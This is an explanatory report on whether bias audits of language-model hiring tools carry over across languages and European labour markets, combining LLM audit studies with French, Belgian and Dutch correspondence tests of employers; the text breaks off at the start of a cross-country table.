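# Do Bias Audits of Hiring AI Transfer Across European Labour Markets and Languages?

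## What a hiring audit measures and what it would mean for it to transfer

A bias audit of a hiring tool tests whether the tool treats groups of applicants differently, for instance women and men, or people whose names suggest different ethnic origins. Researchers have recently run many such audits on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because an employer can give a model a CV and a job description and get back an assessment of the applicant. Most of the audits used English text and American names, so an employer in Antwerp or Lyon still has to ask whether a model that passed one treats groups of applicants equally when they apply in Dutch or French. Transfer is the degree to which an audit result from one language or country predicts the result in another.

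European firms have taken up AI quickly. According to the European Data Portal, the EU's official site for public data, 7.7% of businesses used AI for any purpose in 2021 and 20.0% did in 2025. In Germany, IAB (2026), a public institute for labour market research, found that 5% of establishments used generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code) in 2023 and almost 25% did in 2025. Most of these establishments use common, freely accessible tools, and only a small share train models on their own data. So a German firm that pastes CVs into a chatbot may well be using a model that researchers have audited in English.

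These figures cover every use of AI, and screening applicants is only one of them. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, breaks its 2025 figures down by purpose, from business administration (7.8% of enterprises) to logistics (1.5%), but does not list recruitment separately. In a German survey of personnel managers by the staffing company Randstad (2025) and the ifo economic institute, 70% of firms that use AI in recruiting use it to write job adverts and 55% to place them. Neither task involves judging applicants. The share of European employers that let a model score or rank people is therefore lower than the overall figures, but these sources do not show how much lower.

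### How a language model screens applicants

The simplest way to audit a model is to give it one CV at a time and ask for a score. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used this approach on real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. For each applicant, they gave the model the job requirements, the CV and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They asked it for a written summary of the candidate's qualifications, ratings for experience, professionalism and fit, and an overall recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They analysed only the overall recommendation, but requested the rest because models tend to give better ratings when they first write out their reasons.

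An employer turns scores into decisions by setting a cutoff and inviting everyone who scores at or above it. The cutoff strongly affects what an audit finds, as the arithmetic below shows.

A recruiter can also put two CVs into one prompt and ask which candidate is better. In *Computer says 'no'*, Louis Lippens (2024) of Ghent University tried this with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023. The model correctly noted that two nearly identical profiles differed in ethnic background, but refused when he told it to judge the candidates on that difference. When he sent profiles one at a time, it scored them without such refusals. A model can therefore refuse to judge candidates on ethnicity in one format and still give unequal scores in another. When a prompt does force a choice between two CVs that differ only in the name, the model has no other basis for choosing,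 so a slight preference can decide a large share of the pairs.

An employer with hundreds of applicants may prefer to rank them all by similarity to the vacancy. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated this with 554 CVs, 571 job descriptions and three openly available models (E5-Mistral-7b-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral). Such a model turns each document into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The match between a CV and a job description is measured by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, treated as arrows in space. Wilson and Caliskan took the top 10% of CVs for each vacancy and tested whether any group had more than its share. This method produces no written assessment, so a rejected applicant has no stated reason to contest.

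### How an audit copies the correspondence test

Most of these audits are based on the correspondence test, a method decades older than the models. Researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in a signal such as the name, and compare the replies. A positive reply, such as an invitation to an interview, is called a callback. Researchers assign the names at random, so a consistent difference in callbacks must come from the name and what employers read into it. For a model, the equivalent of a callback is a "yes", a score above the cutoff or a place near the top of the ranking.

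In a paired audit, a model judges the same CV more than once, and only the identity signal changes. With human recruiters, two copies of one CV under different names would reveal the experiment, so field researchers have to vary the layout and details of the applications, which adds noise. A model that receives each application in a separate prompt has no access to the others. Lippens could therefore pair each of 1,920 real Flemish vacancies with 18 CVs that were identical except for the name, covering nine ethnic groups and two genders. He sent all 34,560 combinations to GPT-3.5 in about eight hours in June 2023.

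The other kind of audit uses a real pool of applicants instead of fictitious ones and compares the share of each group that the tool selects. Gaebler and colleagues ran both kinds on GPT-3.5. Their real pool had 801 applicants, of whom 45% were Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic. With the cutoff at 5, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. With the cutoff at 4, it selected White applicants more often, and at 3 it selected the groups at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise. A deeper weakness is that even an even-handed model would select one group more often if that group happened to have more experience.

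To remove that ambiguity, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, changing names, pronouns and similar details. To check that these details conveyed the intended identity, they asked the models to state the race and gender of the invented applicants. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. In the paired audit, GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and White applicants. This difference comes from the identity details, not from differences in the real applicants' qualifications.

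A paired audit can miss bias that comes from parts of an application other than the name. Gaebler and colleagues also removed names and pronouns from the real applications and found that selection rates hardly changed. Models could still infer race and gender from what remained. A tool that ignores names would pass a name-swap test but might still mark people down for a turn of phrase or a type of work history that is more common in one group. The two kinds of audit measure different things, and a result from one kind in English is a poor guide to a result from the other in Dutch.

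### The gap, the ratio and the four-fifths rule

Two numbers summarise a difference in callbacks, and both start from the same pair of rates:

Callback gap = majority callback rate − minority callback rate

Discrimination ratio = minority callback rate ÷ majority callback rate

The gap is measured in percentage points. The ratio has no unit. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a ratio above 1 means the minority group did better. Lippens cites a pooled analysis of field experiments worldwide in which ethnic minority applicants got 29% fewer positive responses than majority applicants, a ratio of 0.71.

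The guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, include a rule of thumb for the ratio. A group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". A smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers or an unusual pool of applicants (EEOC, 2024). Because the comparison is with whichever group has the highest rate, the rule can also flag a tool for selecting too few men or too few White applicants.

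The rule binds no European employer, and its future in the United States is uncertain. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, although the underlying statute stays. The rule is still a common pass mark for audits, and New York City's audit law requires employers to publish the same kind of ratio.

The gap equals the majority rate multiplied by one minus the ratio, so the four-fifths rule flags a tool whenever the gap exceeds one-fifth of the majority rate. If the tool selects half of the majority applicants, the rule flags it when the gap exceeds 10 percentage points. If it selects one in ten, the threshold is 2 points.

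### An invented example

Suppose an employer runs one screening tool on English applications and then on Dutch ones. The figures in this table are invented.

| | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants selected | 50% | 20% |
| Minority applicants selected | 46% | 15% |
| Callback gap | 4 points | 5 points |
| Discrimination ratio | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Four-fifths rule | pass | fail |

The gaps are nearly equal, but the verdicts differ because the two versions have different base rates, meaning the share of applicants that the tool selects. With the Dutch gap of 5 points, the English version would still pass easily, with a ratio of 0.90, while the Dutch version with the English gap of 4 points would have a ratio of exactly 0.80, the threshold.

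The Dutch failure reflects a real disadvantage, because a minority applicant in the Dutch pool is a quarter less likely to get an interview than a majority applicant. But the comparison between the two languages changes if an auditor counts rejections instead. In English the tool rejects 54% of the minority group and 50% of the majority, a ratio of 1.08. In Dutch it rejects 85% and 80%, a ratio of 1.06, so the disparity looks slightly smaller in Dutch.

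In a small applicant pool, a single decision can also change the audit's result. With 100 applicants in each group, the Dutch tool selects 20 from the majority and 15 from the minority. Inviting one more minority applicant would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.80, and the tool would pass.

Base rates shift in real audits too, even when the model, the language and the CVs stay the same. Lippens computed selection rates for his GPT-3.5 scores, which ran from 1 to 100, at every possible cutoff. At a cutoff of 60, 74.92% of applicants with Dutch names would pass, compared with 69.20% of the others, a gap of 5.7 points and a ratio of 0.92. At 75, the rates fall to 18.79% and 16.00%, which narrows the gap to 2.8 points but lowers the ratio to 0.85. An auditor would therefore conclude that the stricter cutoff reduced the bias if they compared gaps, but increased it if they compared ratios.

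GPT-3.5's scores add to the problem because most of them fall on two values. It gave 42% of all applications a score of exactly 70 and another 25% exactly 50, so moving the cutoff from 70 to 71 would drop that 42% at once. With a cutoff of 50, about 97% of applicants would be invited, whereas human employers in field experiments invite roughly 20%. At a 97% rate almost any tool passes, since the minority rate would have to fall below 78% to trigger the rule. If a model gives slightly higher scores in English than in Dutch, an employer who uses one cutoff for both languages unintentionally changes the base rate.

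Lippens obtained his ratios from a statistical model that works in odds, the chance of an invitation divided by the chance of none. The conversion he used is

Discrimination ratio = OR ÷ (1 − P + P × OR)

where OR is the minority group's odds divided by the majority's, and P is the majority's callback rate. Put in an OR of 0.7 for two settings. With P at 75% the discrimination ratio is 0.90, and with P at 20% it is 0.74. A model could thus penalise minority applicants equally in both languages, in terms of odds, and pass in only one of them.

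### Four things that might carry over

The claim that an audit "transfers" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Compliance officers want to know whether a tool passes or fails, but that verdict is the easiest audit result to overrate. If most tools pass in most languages, a tool that passes in English will usually pass in Dutch too, and anyone could predict the Dutch pass without seeing the English audit, so the failures are the informative cases. In the invented example, the verdict did not transfer even though the tool disadvantaged the minority group by a similar amount in both languages.

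The direction of the gap, meaning which group is selected at a higher rate, can change without changing the verdict. Suppose the Dutch version had selected 46% of the majority and 50% of the minority. Both versions would pass with a ratio of 0.92, but a different group would be losing interviews. The direction can't be assumed even within English. Gaebler and colleagues found models favouring minority applicants and noted that other researchers had reported the opposite.

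Audits with more than two groups also produce a ranking from best to worst treated. This ranking can transfer only if both settings have the same groups, and often they do not. Even when they do, the differences between groups may be too small for the ranking to be reliable. At the cutoff of 75, Lippens found ratios, relative to Dutch names, of 0.81 for Asian names, 0.83 for Eastern European and Hispanic names, 0.84 for Black American, 0.85 for Arab, 0.86 for Turkish and Central African, and 0.93 for White American. Repeating the experiment could plausibly reorder the groups between 0.83 and 0.86, but the lowest and highest ratios are further apart.

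The most demanding sense of transfer is that the size of the gap carries over, and it depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the English audit, the tool selects 50% of the majority and 46% of the minority. If it selects 20% of the majority in a Dutch setting, it will select 16% of the minority if the 4-point gap carries over, or 18.4% if the ratio of 0.92 does. Both forecasts are reasonable. Some audits support neither, because they report only a difference in average scores. Gaebler and colleagues express their main results in standard deviations of the rating, and converting those into a four-fifths verdict requires the full spread of scores and a cutoff.

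### What differs between one setting and another

The prompt language is the language of the instructions, the vacancy and the CV, which usually change together. Gaebler and colleagues tested four rewordings of their English prompt, which they made by having GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back. The effects of race and gender on GPT-3.5's ratings varied only modestly between the rewordings. GPT-3.5 always read English, so the test measures the effect of wording but not of language.

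The names and groups an audit tests depend on the country. Gaebler and colleagues drew their names from the voter file of North Carolina. Wilson and Caliskan gave every applicant the surname Williams, which Black and white Americans are about equally likely to have, so that only the first name signalled race. Neither method has an obvious equivalent in Flanders or France. The official American categories (Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and white) do not single out people of Turkish or Moroccan descent, who are among the groups worth covering in a Belgian audit. Surveys also show that names vary in how well they signal a group. Within a group, the choice of names can matter more than the group itself. Two of Lippens's male Central African names differed by 7 points in average score, while no group differed from the Dutch-named applicants by more than 2.4 points. He warns, however,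 that some names appeared too rarely for firm comparisons.

CV conventions are easier to overlook. The template that Lippens took from the Flemish public employment service includes a date of birth, a nationality and whether the applicant owns a vehicle. He set the nationality to Belgian on every CV. The nationality line is an explicit cue because it states the applicant's status outright, while the name is an implicit cue. When a CV with a Turkish name includes this line, the model has information that the applicant is a citizen. Without the line, the applicant's citizenship would be unclear, which might affect the model's output.

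Vacancies also differ. Of the Flemish adverts in the sample, 94% mentioned Dutch, 41% French and 40% English, so a foreign-sounding name could raise a question about language skills that rarely comes up for a teaching post in Texas. Gaebler and colleagues changed only the location, replacing the diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5 showed similar disparities. This is modest transfer, since both places are American and the language, names and applications stayed the same.

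Audits can also differ in the version of the model they test. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers shape its behaviour, including how it treats groups, in a stage called post-training. Gaebler and colleagues give post-training as one reason why audits of different models disagree, since it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. Lippens used the version of GPT-3.5 dated 13 June 2023 so that others could repeat his experiment, but OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. If his Dutch result is compared with an English audit of a 2025 model, the two differ in language, names, type of CV and model generation. To attribute a difference in results to language, a researcher has to hold the other three fixed.

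## Tests of employers in Belgium, France and the Netherlands

Researchers have run correspondence tests in Belgium, France and the Netherlands for many years, providing a good deal of evidence on how human recruiters would have treated the names used in a Dutch or French audit of a model. The tests are also relevant to whether audits transfer, because if the penalty for a name varies widely within one country, where the language stays the same, a difference between an English audit and a French one may have nothing to do with language.

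### A national test in France

The most detailed figures come from *Discrimination à l'embauche des personnes d'origine supposée maghrébine* (2021), by Dares, the French labour ministry's research and statistics directorate. Between December 2019 and April 2021, with a break during the first Covid lockdown, its team answered 2,400 vacancies across mainland France in 11 occupational categories, from kitchen assistant to production engineer. Each employer received four applications, from a woman and a man with French names and a woman and a man with North African names, for a total of 9,600. The CVs differed enough to avoid suspicion, and the team rotated the names among them from one vacancy to the next so that no group always had the better CV.

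None of the French CVs mentioned nationality. Dares argues that French employers assume an applicant is French if the CV doesn't state a nationality, because special rules apply to hiring foreigners and foreign applicants have good reason to state theirs. If so, the test measures how employers respond to origin, not to doubts about an applicant's right to work. Lippens's Flemish CVs, by contrast, stated Belgian nationality.

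Employers called back 33.3% of the applicants with French names and 22.8% of those with North African names, a gap of 10.5 points and a discrimination ratio of 0.68. Dares reports the inverse ratio, 1.5, meaning that applicants with North African names have to send one and a half times as many applications as those with French names to get the same number of callbacks.

Most of the gap in callbacks came from employers who never gave an informative reply. This happened to 56.6% of the North African applicants and 49.6% of the French ones, a difference of 7 points. Employers explicitly refused 20.6% and 17.1% respectively, a difference of 3.5 points. A real applicant who hears nothing cannot know that a similar candidate got an interview, which is one reason researchers need fictitious applicants to detect the difference.

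The overall rates also don't show how many employers treated the applicants unequally. *Discrimination à l'embauche*, Arnoult and Rémy's new analysis of the same data, which a journal accepted in July 2025, counts the outcomes vacancy by vacancy. Employers called back nobody in 52% of cases and equal numbers from each group in 17%. They favoured the French names in 23% of cases and the North African names in 8%. The 8% suggests that not all of the 23% is discrimination, since a recruiter with four similar CVs may stop at the first good one, which will sometimes favour one group and sometimes the other. The 15-point difference is harder to explain by chance.

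Before the first pandemic lockdown, French employers called back 38.9% of applicants with French names and 26.2% of those with North African names. From July 2020 the rates were 30.8% and 21.3%. The ratio between them moved only from 0.67 to 0.69, while the gap shrank from 12.7 to 9.5 percentage points. Dares describes the difference between the groups as stable, which fits the ratio. The earlier ratio would therefore have predicted the later period better than the earlier gap. This is one case in one country, but it gives some reason to compare ratios when base rates differ.

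### Occupation, labour shortage and experience

The ratio of 0.68 is an average across jobs in which employers behaved quite differently. Dares published the callback rates in the table, and the gaps and ratios are calculated from them.

| | French names | North African names | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 33.3% | 22.8% | 10.5 | 0.68 |
| Low-skilled jobs | 33.0% | 18.1% | 14.9 | 0.55 |
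| Professional jobs without staff to manage | 38.1% | 28.8% | 9.3 | 0.76 |
| Professional jobs with staff to manage | 24.5% | 20.1% | 4.4 | 0.82 |
| Hard-to-fill occupations | 49.8% | 36.8% | 13.0 | 0.74 |
| Other occupations | 29.2% | 19.3% | 9.9 | 0.66 |
| Mostly male occupations | 38.7% | 27.3% | 11.4 | 0.71 |
| Mixed occupations | 30.5% | 20.9% | 9.6 | 0.69 |
| Mostly female occupations | 22.1% | 12.6% | 9.5 | 0.57 |
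| Applicants aged 48 to 55 | 14.0% | 12.7% | 1.3 | 0.91 |

Skill level made the clearest difference. Under the American four-fifths rule, French employers would fail badly in low-skilled jobs and pass narrowly in jobs that involve managing staff, even though the country, language, period and method are the same. After accounting for the other characteristics of jobs and applicants, Dares still found less discrimination in skilled jobs, but the differences by share of women, labour shortage, age and the social class suggested by a first name were no longer statistically significant.

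In theory, labour shortages should reduce discrimination, because an employer who turns away a suitable applicant loses more when few others apply. Baert, Cockx and colleagues (2015) tested this idea on young job seekers in Flanders in *Is There Less Discrimination in Occupations Where Recruitment Is Difficult?* In occupations where vacancies were hard to fill, employers invited applicants with foreign-sounding names as often as the others. In occupations with plenty of candidates, applicants with foreign-sounding names had to send twice as many applications to get the same number of invitations, a ratio of about 0.5.

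In the French data, whether discrimination was lower in hard-to-fill occupations depends on the measure. The gap in callback rates was larger in percentage points, but the ratio was closer to equality, because employers in those occupations called back far more people from both groups. The comparison also rests on only two occupations, kitchen assistants and software developers. The French result is therefore a weak test of the Belgian one. It does show that a shortage of staff doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since restaurants struggled to recruit kitchen assistants and Dares still found one of the largest differences there.

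Discrimination can vary with the terms of a job within the same occupation. Arnoult and Rémy matched the vacancies to the text of the adverts and found that employers favoured the French names in 31% of vacancies for fixed-term contracts of three to six months and 22% of those for permanent posts. The share was lower still for fixed-term contracts of more than six months. Grouping all fixed-term contracts together averages these opposite effects, which may be why earlier French tests found no difference between fixed-term and permanent jobs. Employers who asked for higher qualifications than usual for the occupation also favoured French names less often.

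Arnoult and Rémy argue that employers put less effort into choosing someone for a short contract, and so rely more on stereotypes. In their account, employers take more care over a longer fixed-term post, but a mistake still matters less than in a permanent job. This explanation fits the pattern, although the test did not measure how long employers spent reading each CV.

Belgian evidence on such factors is mixed. In a field experiment published in 2023, Lippens and colleagues examined many of them together, including labour shortage, customer contact, organisation size and the diversity of managers. According to Arnoult and Rémy, few of these factors significantly changed how much employers discriminated against applicants of foreign origin. An earlier Belgian experiment by Baert and colleagues found that work experience had a large effect, and that applicants with twenty years of experience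 faced no unequal treatment.

The French figures for the oldest applicants, who had about thirty years of experience, point in the same direction, with a ratio of 0.91, but the sample is much too small to confirm the pattern. Dares sent only 960 such applications, so the two rates represent about 67 and 61 callbacks. It also tested this age group only for jobs with staff to manage, where the penalty was smaller.

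### Separating religion from origin

A North African name in France suggests both a foreign origin and a religion, so a test that compares it with a French name can't show which of the two an employer objects to. Adida, Laitin and Valfort (2010), in *Identifying barriers to Muslim integration in France*, separated the two by giving fictitious applicants the same origin but different religions. The applicants were women of Senegalese descent, because France's Senegalese community includes both Muslims and Christians.

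National Geographic's *Fake CVs reveal discrimination against Muslims in French job market* describes the design. Khadija Diouf and Marie Diouf were both 24 and single, with three years of experience in secretarial or accounting jobs. Khadija had worked for Secours Islamique, a Muslim charity, and Marie for the Catholic equivalent. In spring 2009 the researchers collected adverts for such jobs from the national employment agency and grouped them into similar pairs. One employer in each pair received Marie's CV and the other Khadija's. Both employers also received a CV from Aurélie Ménard, who had a French name and no religious connections. Aurélie did equally well with both sets of employers, which suggests that the sets were comparable.

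Marie got a positive reply to 21% of her applications and Khadija to 8%, a ratio of 0.38. According to the newspaper Dawn, the researchers sent 275 pairs of CVs, so Khadija got about 22 positive replies. Eight more would have raised the ratio to roughly 0.52, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though its direction is clear.

A decade later, *Anti-Muslim discrimination in France* (Valfort, 2020) reported a larger experiment that also varied how religious the applicants were. Valfort sent one application per vacancy for accounting jobs between September 2013 and September 2014, and 3,331 of them came from Christians and Muslims. All of these applicants had the surname Haddad, had grown up in Beirut and had become French citizens in 2008. Their first names (Michel and Nathalie, or Mohammed and Samira) and a Catholic or Muslim school in Lebanon showed the religion they were born into.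 A line about volunteering for a Catholic, Muslim or secular Scout association showed whether they still practised it.

Before relying on the Scouting line, Valfort surveyed recruiters to check that they would understand it. She wrote to 2,200, and 206 answered. Most of them judged religion equally important to the Catholic and Muslim Scouts and unimportant to the secular ones. The response rate was 9.3%, so the other recruiters may have judged differently, but few researchers who run name-based tests check their signals with employers at all.

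Employers called back 18.4% of the Christians and 11.7% of the Muslims, a ratio of 0.64. Most of this difference came from applicants who practised their religion, among whom 20.8% of Christians and 10.4% of Muslims were called back, a ratio of 0.50. Practising raised the callback rate for Christians and lowered it for Muslims. Practising Muslim men with ordinary CVs had the lowest rate, 4.2%, compared with 10.9% for similar Christian men. An outstanding CV raised the rate from 7.2% to 13.2% for practising Muslims and from 17.2% to 24.8% for practising Christians, so it did not close the gap.

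In Valfort's experiment, employers called back 12.9% of non-practising Muslims and 16.1% of non-practising Christians, a ratio of 0.80. The difference was not statistically significant, and Valfort concludes that non-practising Muslims face no discrimination. But the experiment was too small to distinguish equal treatment from a moderate penalty.

Valfort's overall ratio of 0.64 is close to the 0.68 that Dares found, but they measure different things. Dares compared applicants with French and North African names, while Valfort compared two groups of Lebanese immigrants, so her ratio excludes any penalty that both groups face for being immigrants. For the same reason, an auditor who replaces "Michel" with "Mohammed" and keeps the surname Haddad tests for a different kind of bias than one who changes the whole name.

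Employers' reasons for rejecting applicants are harder to establish than the rejections themselves. Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes dealing with a group, from statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses group membership to guess how productive someone will be. Valfort looked for signs of dislike in how employers treated applicants they had already rejected. Muslims were less likely to be told of the rejection, and the messages they got were less friendly. Both differences are statistically weak, and the first is not significant even at the 10% level, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

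### Gender and signs of fluency

Dares found almost the same penalty for North African women and men. Edo and Jacquemet, who also tested French employers, found a smaller origin penalty for women than for men. They added an explicit sign of language fluency to half of their applications, which removed the penalty among women and had a weaker effect among men.

This suggests that some employers treated a foreign-sounding name as a sign of poor French. Stating fluency on the CV could therefore change a test's result considerably. Valfort stated in every cover letter that the applicant had attended bilingual schools and spoke perfect French, so doubts about language are unlikely to explain the difference between her Christian and Muslim applicants. Dares sent equivalent CVs under all four identities but did not test the effect of stating fluency. The difference in results on gender may be due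 to the fluency statement or to the occupations, and the published figures do not show which.

Details about family and time out of work also affect callbacks. *Y a-t-il de la discrimination à l’embauche selon le sexe* (Arnoult, Ruault and colleagues, 2021) used the Dares applications to compare men and women with North African names. Women received more callbacks than men when the CV gave no information about family or time out of work. The advantage shrank when the CV mentioned a partner, children, being single or a recent period of inactivity. An auditor who uses CVs without these details could report that employers favour women and miss how much of that advantage depends on the omission.

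Valfort also found that employers preferred women, whose callback rate was 9.4 points higher than men's. She links this to the type of job, since earlier tests had found that employers favour women for posts with less responsibility and men for posts with more. The accounting jobs in her experiment were posts with less responsibility.

### Different minorities in the Dutch tests

The Dutch study *Etnische discriminatie op de Nederlandse arbeidsmarkt* (2019) compares the most groups, with names from 35 minorities, far more than any of the French tests. Researchers sent 4,211 applications to vacancies in ten occupations. Discrimination rates varied considerably, mainly between Western and non-Western groups. There was little systematic variation by gender, region or occupation. Adding personal information to the applications did not reduce discrimination, whereas the fluency signal in France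 did.

The experiment covered 35 minorities and the Dutch majority, with an average of only 117 applications per group. That is enough to compare broad categories but not to rank individual groups, such as Turkish and Moroccan applicants, with any confidence. All the applicants were in their early twenties with about four years of work experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about older workers.

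A smaller Dutch test shows that employers can look considerably more or less fair depending on which minority researchers choose. In 2015 the Netherlands Institute for Social Research, a government think tank, sent 504 applications to 176 vacancies in The Hague. According to DutchNews' *Kevin is more popular with employers than Rachid and Arun* (2015), employers invited 34% of applicants with Dutch names and 23% of those with Hindustani names, a ratio of 0.68. Hindustani names belong mainly to families of Indian descent who came to the Netherlands from Suriname. Applicants with Dutch names were almost twice as likely to be invited as those with Moroccan names, so the Moroccan ratio was only a little above 0.5.

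A test of young men applying for low-skilled work found a much larger penalty. Criminologists sent 520 applications for jobs in construction, technical work and logistics, all from a 20-year-old man, varying his criminal record and whether his surname was Dutch or Arabic-sounding. According to DutchNews' *Violent criminals more likely to get a job than ethnic minorities* (2017), among applications with no criminal record, 32% of those with a Dutch name succeeded, against 9% of those with a foreign name, a ratio of 0.28. Even an applicant with a Dutch name and a conviction for violence did better than one with an Arabic name and no such conviction.

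The Dutch-named applicants had nearly the same success rate in both tests, 34% and 32%, so base rates do not explain why the ratios differ so much. The two tests also differed in age, sex, occupation and minority group, and the results do not separate the effects of these differences. The criminologists divided their 520 applications among several kinds of criminal record, which left them with a small sample. One of them, Chantal van den Berg, warned against generalising from it.

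Not every Dutch test found a division between Western and non-Western minorities. In an experiment for the social affairs ministry, researchers placed 1,700 fictitious CVs in online databases and waited for employers to find them. Native Dutch candidates were twice as likely to be invited as candidates of Moroccan, Turkish, Polish or Surinamese background, according to DutchNews' *Native Dutch twice as likely as minorities to be picked out* (2015). Polish candidates did about as badly as the others. The recruitment channel may partly explain this, because employers who search a database approach only the candidates who stand out, whereas employers who advertise a job must deal with everyone who applies.

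### The stage at which employers discriminate

CV databases let researchers observe a step that ordinary correspondence tests miss, because employers see a short profile before deciding whether to open the full CV. Blommaert (2013), in *Are Joris and Renske more employable than Rashid and Samira?*, studied this decision separately from whether employers reacted positively to the candidate. Employers were 50% more likely to open the CV of a majority candidate than that of an equivalent minority candidate, and majority candidates were 60% more likely to get a positive reaction. The corresponding discrimination ratios are 0.67 for views and 0.63 for positive reactions.

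The two figures are close, which means that most of the disadvantage arose before the employer had read the CV. If only employers who opened the CV reacted positively, the ratio among them is 0.63 divided by 0.67, or about 0.94. This rough calculation from rounded figures suggests that minority candidates did almost as well as majority candidates once an employer had looked at their qualifications.

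Audits of language models usually give the model the full CV, so they test a step at which Blommaert's employers discriminated relatively little. An employer who uses a model to score every application might remove discrimination that occurs before anyone reads the CV, but might also add discrimination if the model penalises names. To tell which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare the whole process with and without the model, from the first list of candidates to the invitations.

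### Why one national figure is not enough

Dares lists the results of earlier French tests that compared French and North African names. Converted into discrimination ratios, they are:

- 0.50 and 0.25 in two tests from 2006
- 0.25 and 0.56 in two tests from 2011
- 0.67 in a test from 2012
- 0.77 in a test from 2016

Dares warns that the French tests covered different parts of the labour market and can't show how discrimination has changed overall. The two tests from 2006 differ by a factor of two, as do the two from 2011, so the difference between tests in a single year is almost as large as the apparent improvement in employers' fairness over the decade. The 2016 test, which had the most favourable ratio, covered only 40 companies, each with more than 1,000 employees.

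The researchers concluded that 12 of those 40 companies discriminated against applicants with North African names. An average ratio of 0.77 can come from many employers who discriminate slightly or from a few who discriminate heavily, and the difference matters greatly to applicants. Another French experiment covered 110 of the country's 250 largest listed companies and found that applicants of North African origin had 20% less access to interviews. The 0.77 ratio and the 20% gap are both more favourable than the 0.68 ratio for employers of all sizes.

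The choice of benchmark therefore matters when auditing a model. Suppose a model gives a ratio of 0.75 when it screens French CVs. That is slightly better than the national ratio of 0.68 for human recruiters and clearly better than their 0.55 for low-skilled jobs, but worse than their 0.82 for jobs with staff to manage. The sensible comparison is with human employers recruiting for the same kind of job, with the same groups and the same information on the CV. Even then, the human figure may come from only a few dozen callbacks.

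### Offers, pay and unadvertised jobs

Researchers usually decline the interviews offered to their fictitious applicants, so they don't find out who would have received a job offer. Valfort describes an exception in France, where Cediey and Foroni sent actors to the interviews. Minority applicants were less likely to get an interview and, once they had one, less likely to get the job. When both stages disadvantage the same group, the disadvantage compounds. For example, a ratio of 0.68 for callbacks and an invented ratio of 0.80 for offers after an interview would multiply to 0.54 for the whole process.

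Valfort infers that her estimates are conservative. She also cites a theoretical model by Cahuc and colleagues, in which discrimination in interview invitations poorly predicts discrimination in hiring. The model supports her inference less than the actors do, because a poor predictor can be wrong in either direction. An employer might invite minority applicants for appearances and never hire them, or invite few of them but treat those few fairly.

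Correspondence tests also can't measure pay, since fictitious applicants never negotiate a salary. Arnoult and Rémy found that more than a third of the French adverts did not state a salary, rising to half for skilled jobs. Employers who left out the salary favoured French names less often at the callback stage. They may also have left more to negotiate afterwards, so equal callbacks for these jobs would not rule out unequal pay.

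The tests cover only advertised jobs or candidates listed in a database. Dares took its vacancies from job sites and left out those that were handled by recruitment agencies or that required applicants to phone or come in person. Valfort used only the national employment agency's website. She expects employers who advertise there to be more open to diversity than those who recruit through their networks. If so, her results understate discrimination in the wider labour market. Public-sector jobs are rare in her sample because the French state recruits mainly through competitive examinations.

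When employers fill jobs through current staff, people without contacts in the firm may not hear of the vacancy, so informal hiring can disadvantage a group even if no recruiter compares two CVs. Other kinds of data can capture some of this disadvantage. Arnoult (2023), in *Le risque discriminatoire diminue-t-il avec le niveau de diplôme ?*, compares the results of the Dares test with gaps in people's position on the labour market and with their own reports of discrimination. Labour-market gaps reflect every stage and channel of hiring, but they also reflect differences in education, experience and the jobs people apply for, which a correspondence test is designed to exclude.

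## Comparisons of hiring discrimination between countries

German and American correspondence tests usually differ in much more than the country. In the experiments available up to 2016, researchers in Germany used only Turkish names, while most in the United States used Black American or Hispanic ones. German applicants also send far more documents, including school grades and apprenticeship reports, with a first application than applicants in most other countries do. The tests also cover different jobs and years. Any of these differences could explain a worse discrimination ratio in one country.

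Researchers comparing countries deal with differences between hiring tests in two ways. They pool many separate tests in a meta-analysis and adjust statistically for the differences they can record, or they run a single design in several countries so that the applicants, jobs and dates match from the start. The second approach gives a cleaner comparison but far less data.

Both approaches concern human employers. A language model might treat applicants more uniformly across countries than employers do, because firms in every country can use the same model. But an auditor who compares a model with local recruiters, or who suspects that it reproduces local hiring patterns, needs to know how much those patterns differ between countries.

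### Ninety-seven experiments in nine countries

The largest comparison of levels between countries comes from Quillian, Heath and colleagues (2019), in *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?* They combined 97 field experiments with 200,012 applications from Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Some experiments tested several minorities, so the data contain 159 estimates. The model, slightly simplified, is

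ln(R) = country effect + group effect + effects of test features + study deviation + sampling error

R is the majority's callback rate divided by the minority's, which is the inverse of the discrimination ratio. The test features include the applicants' education, the type of job and the year. The study deviation covers everything else that makes studies' results differ.

Because the equation uses logarithms, the effects multiply when converted back. For example, the predicted discrimination ratio for Black applicants in the United States is 0.74. The model's factor for France is 1.43, so the prediction for Black applicants in France is 0.74 ÷ 1.43, or 0.52.

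The *Online Supplement for "Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?"* (2019) lists predictions for every country. For each country, the table gives the predictions for the group with the most estimates, converted into discrimination ratios. The predictions apply to written applications in 2000 from people with at most a secondary education.

| Country | Group | Estimates | Ratio | 95% interval |
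|---|---|---|---|---|
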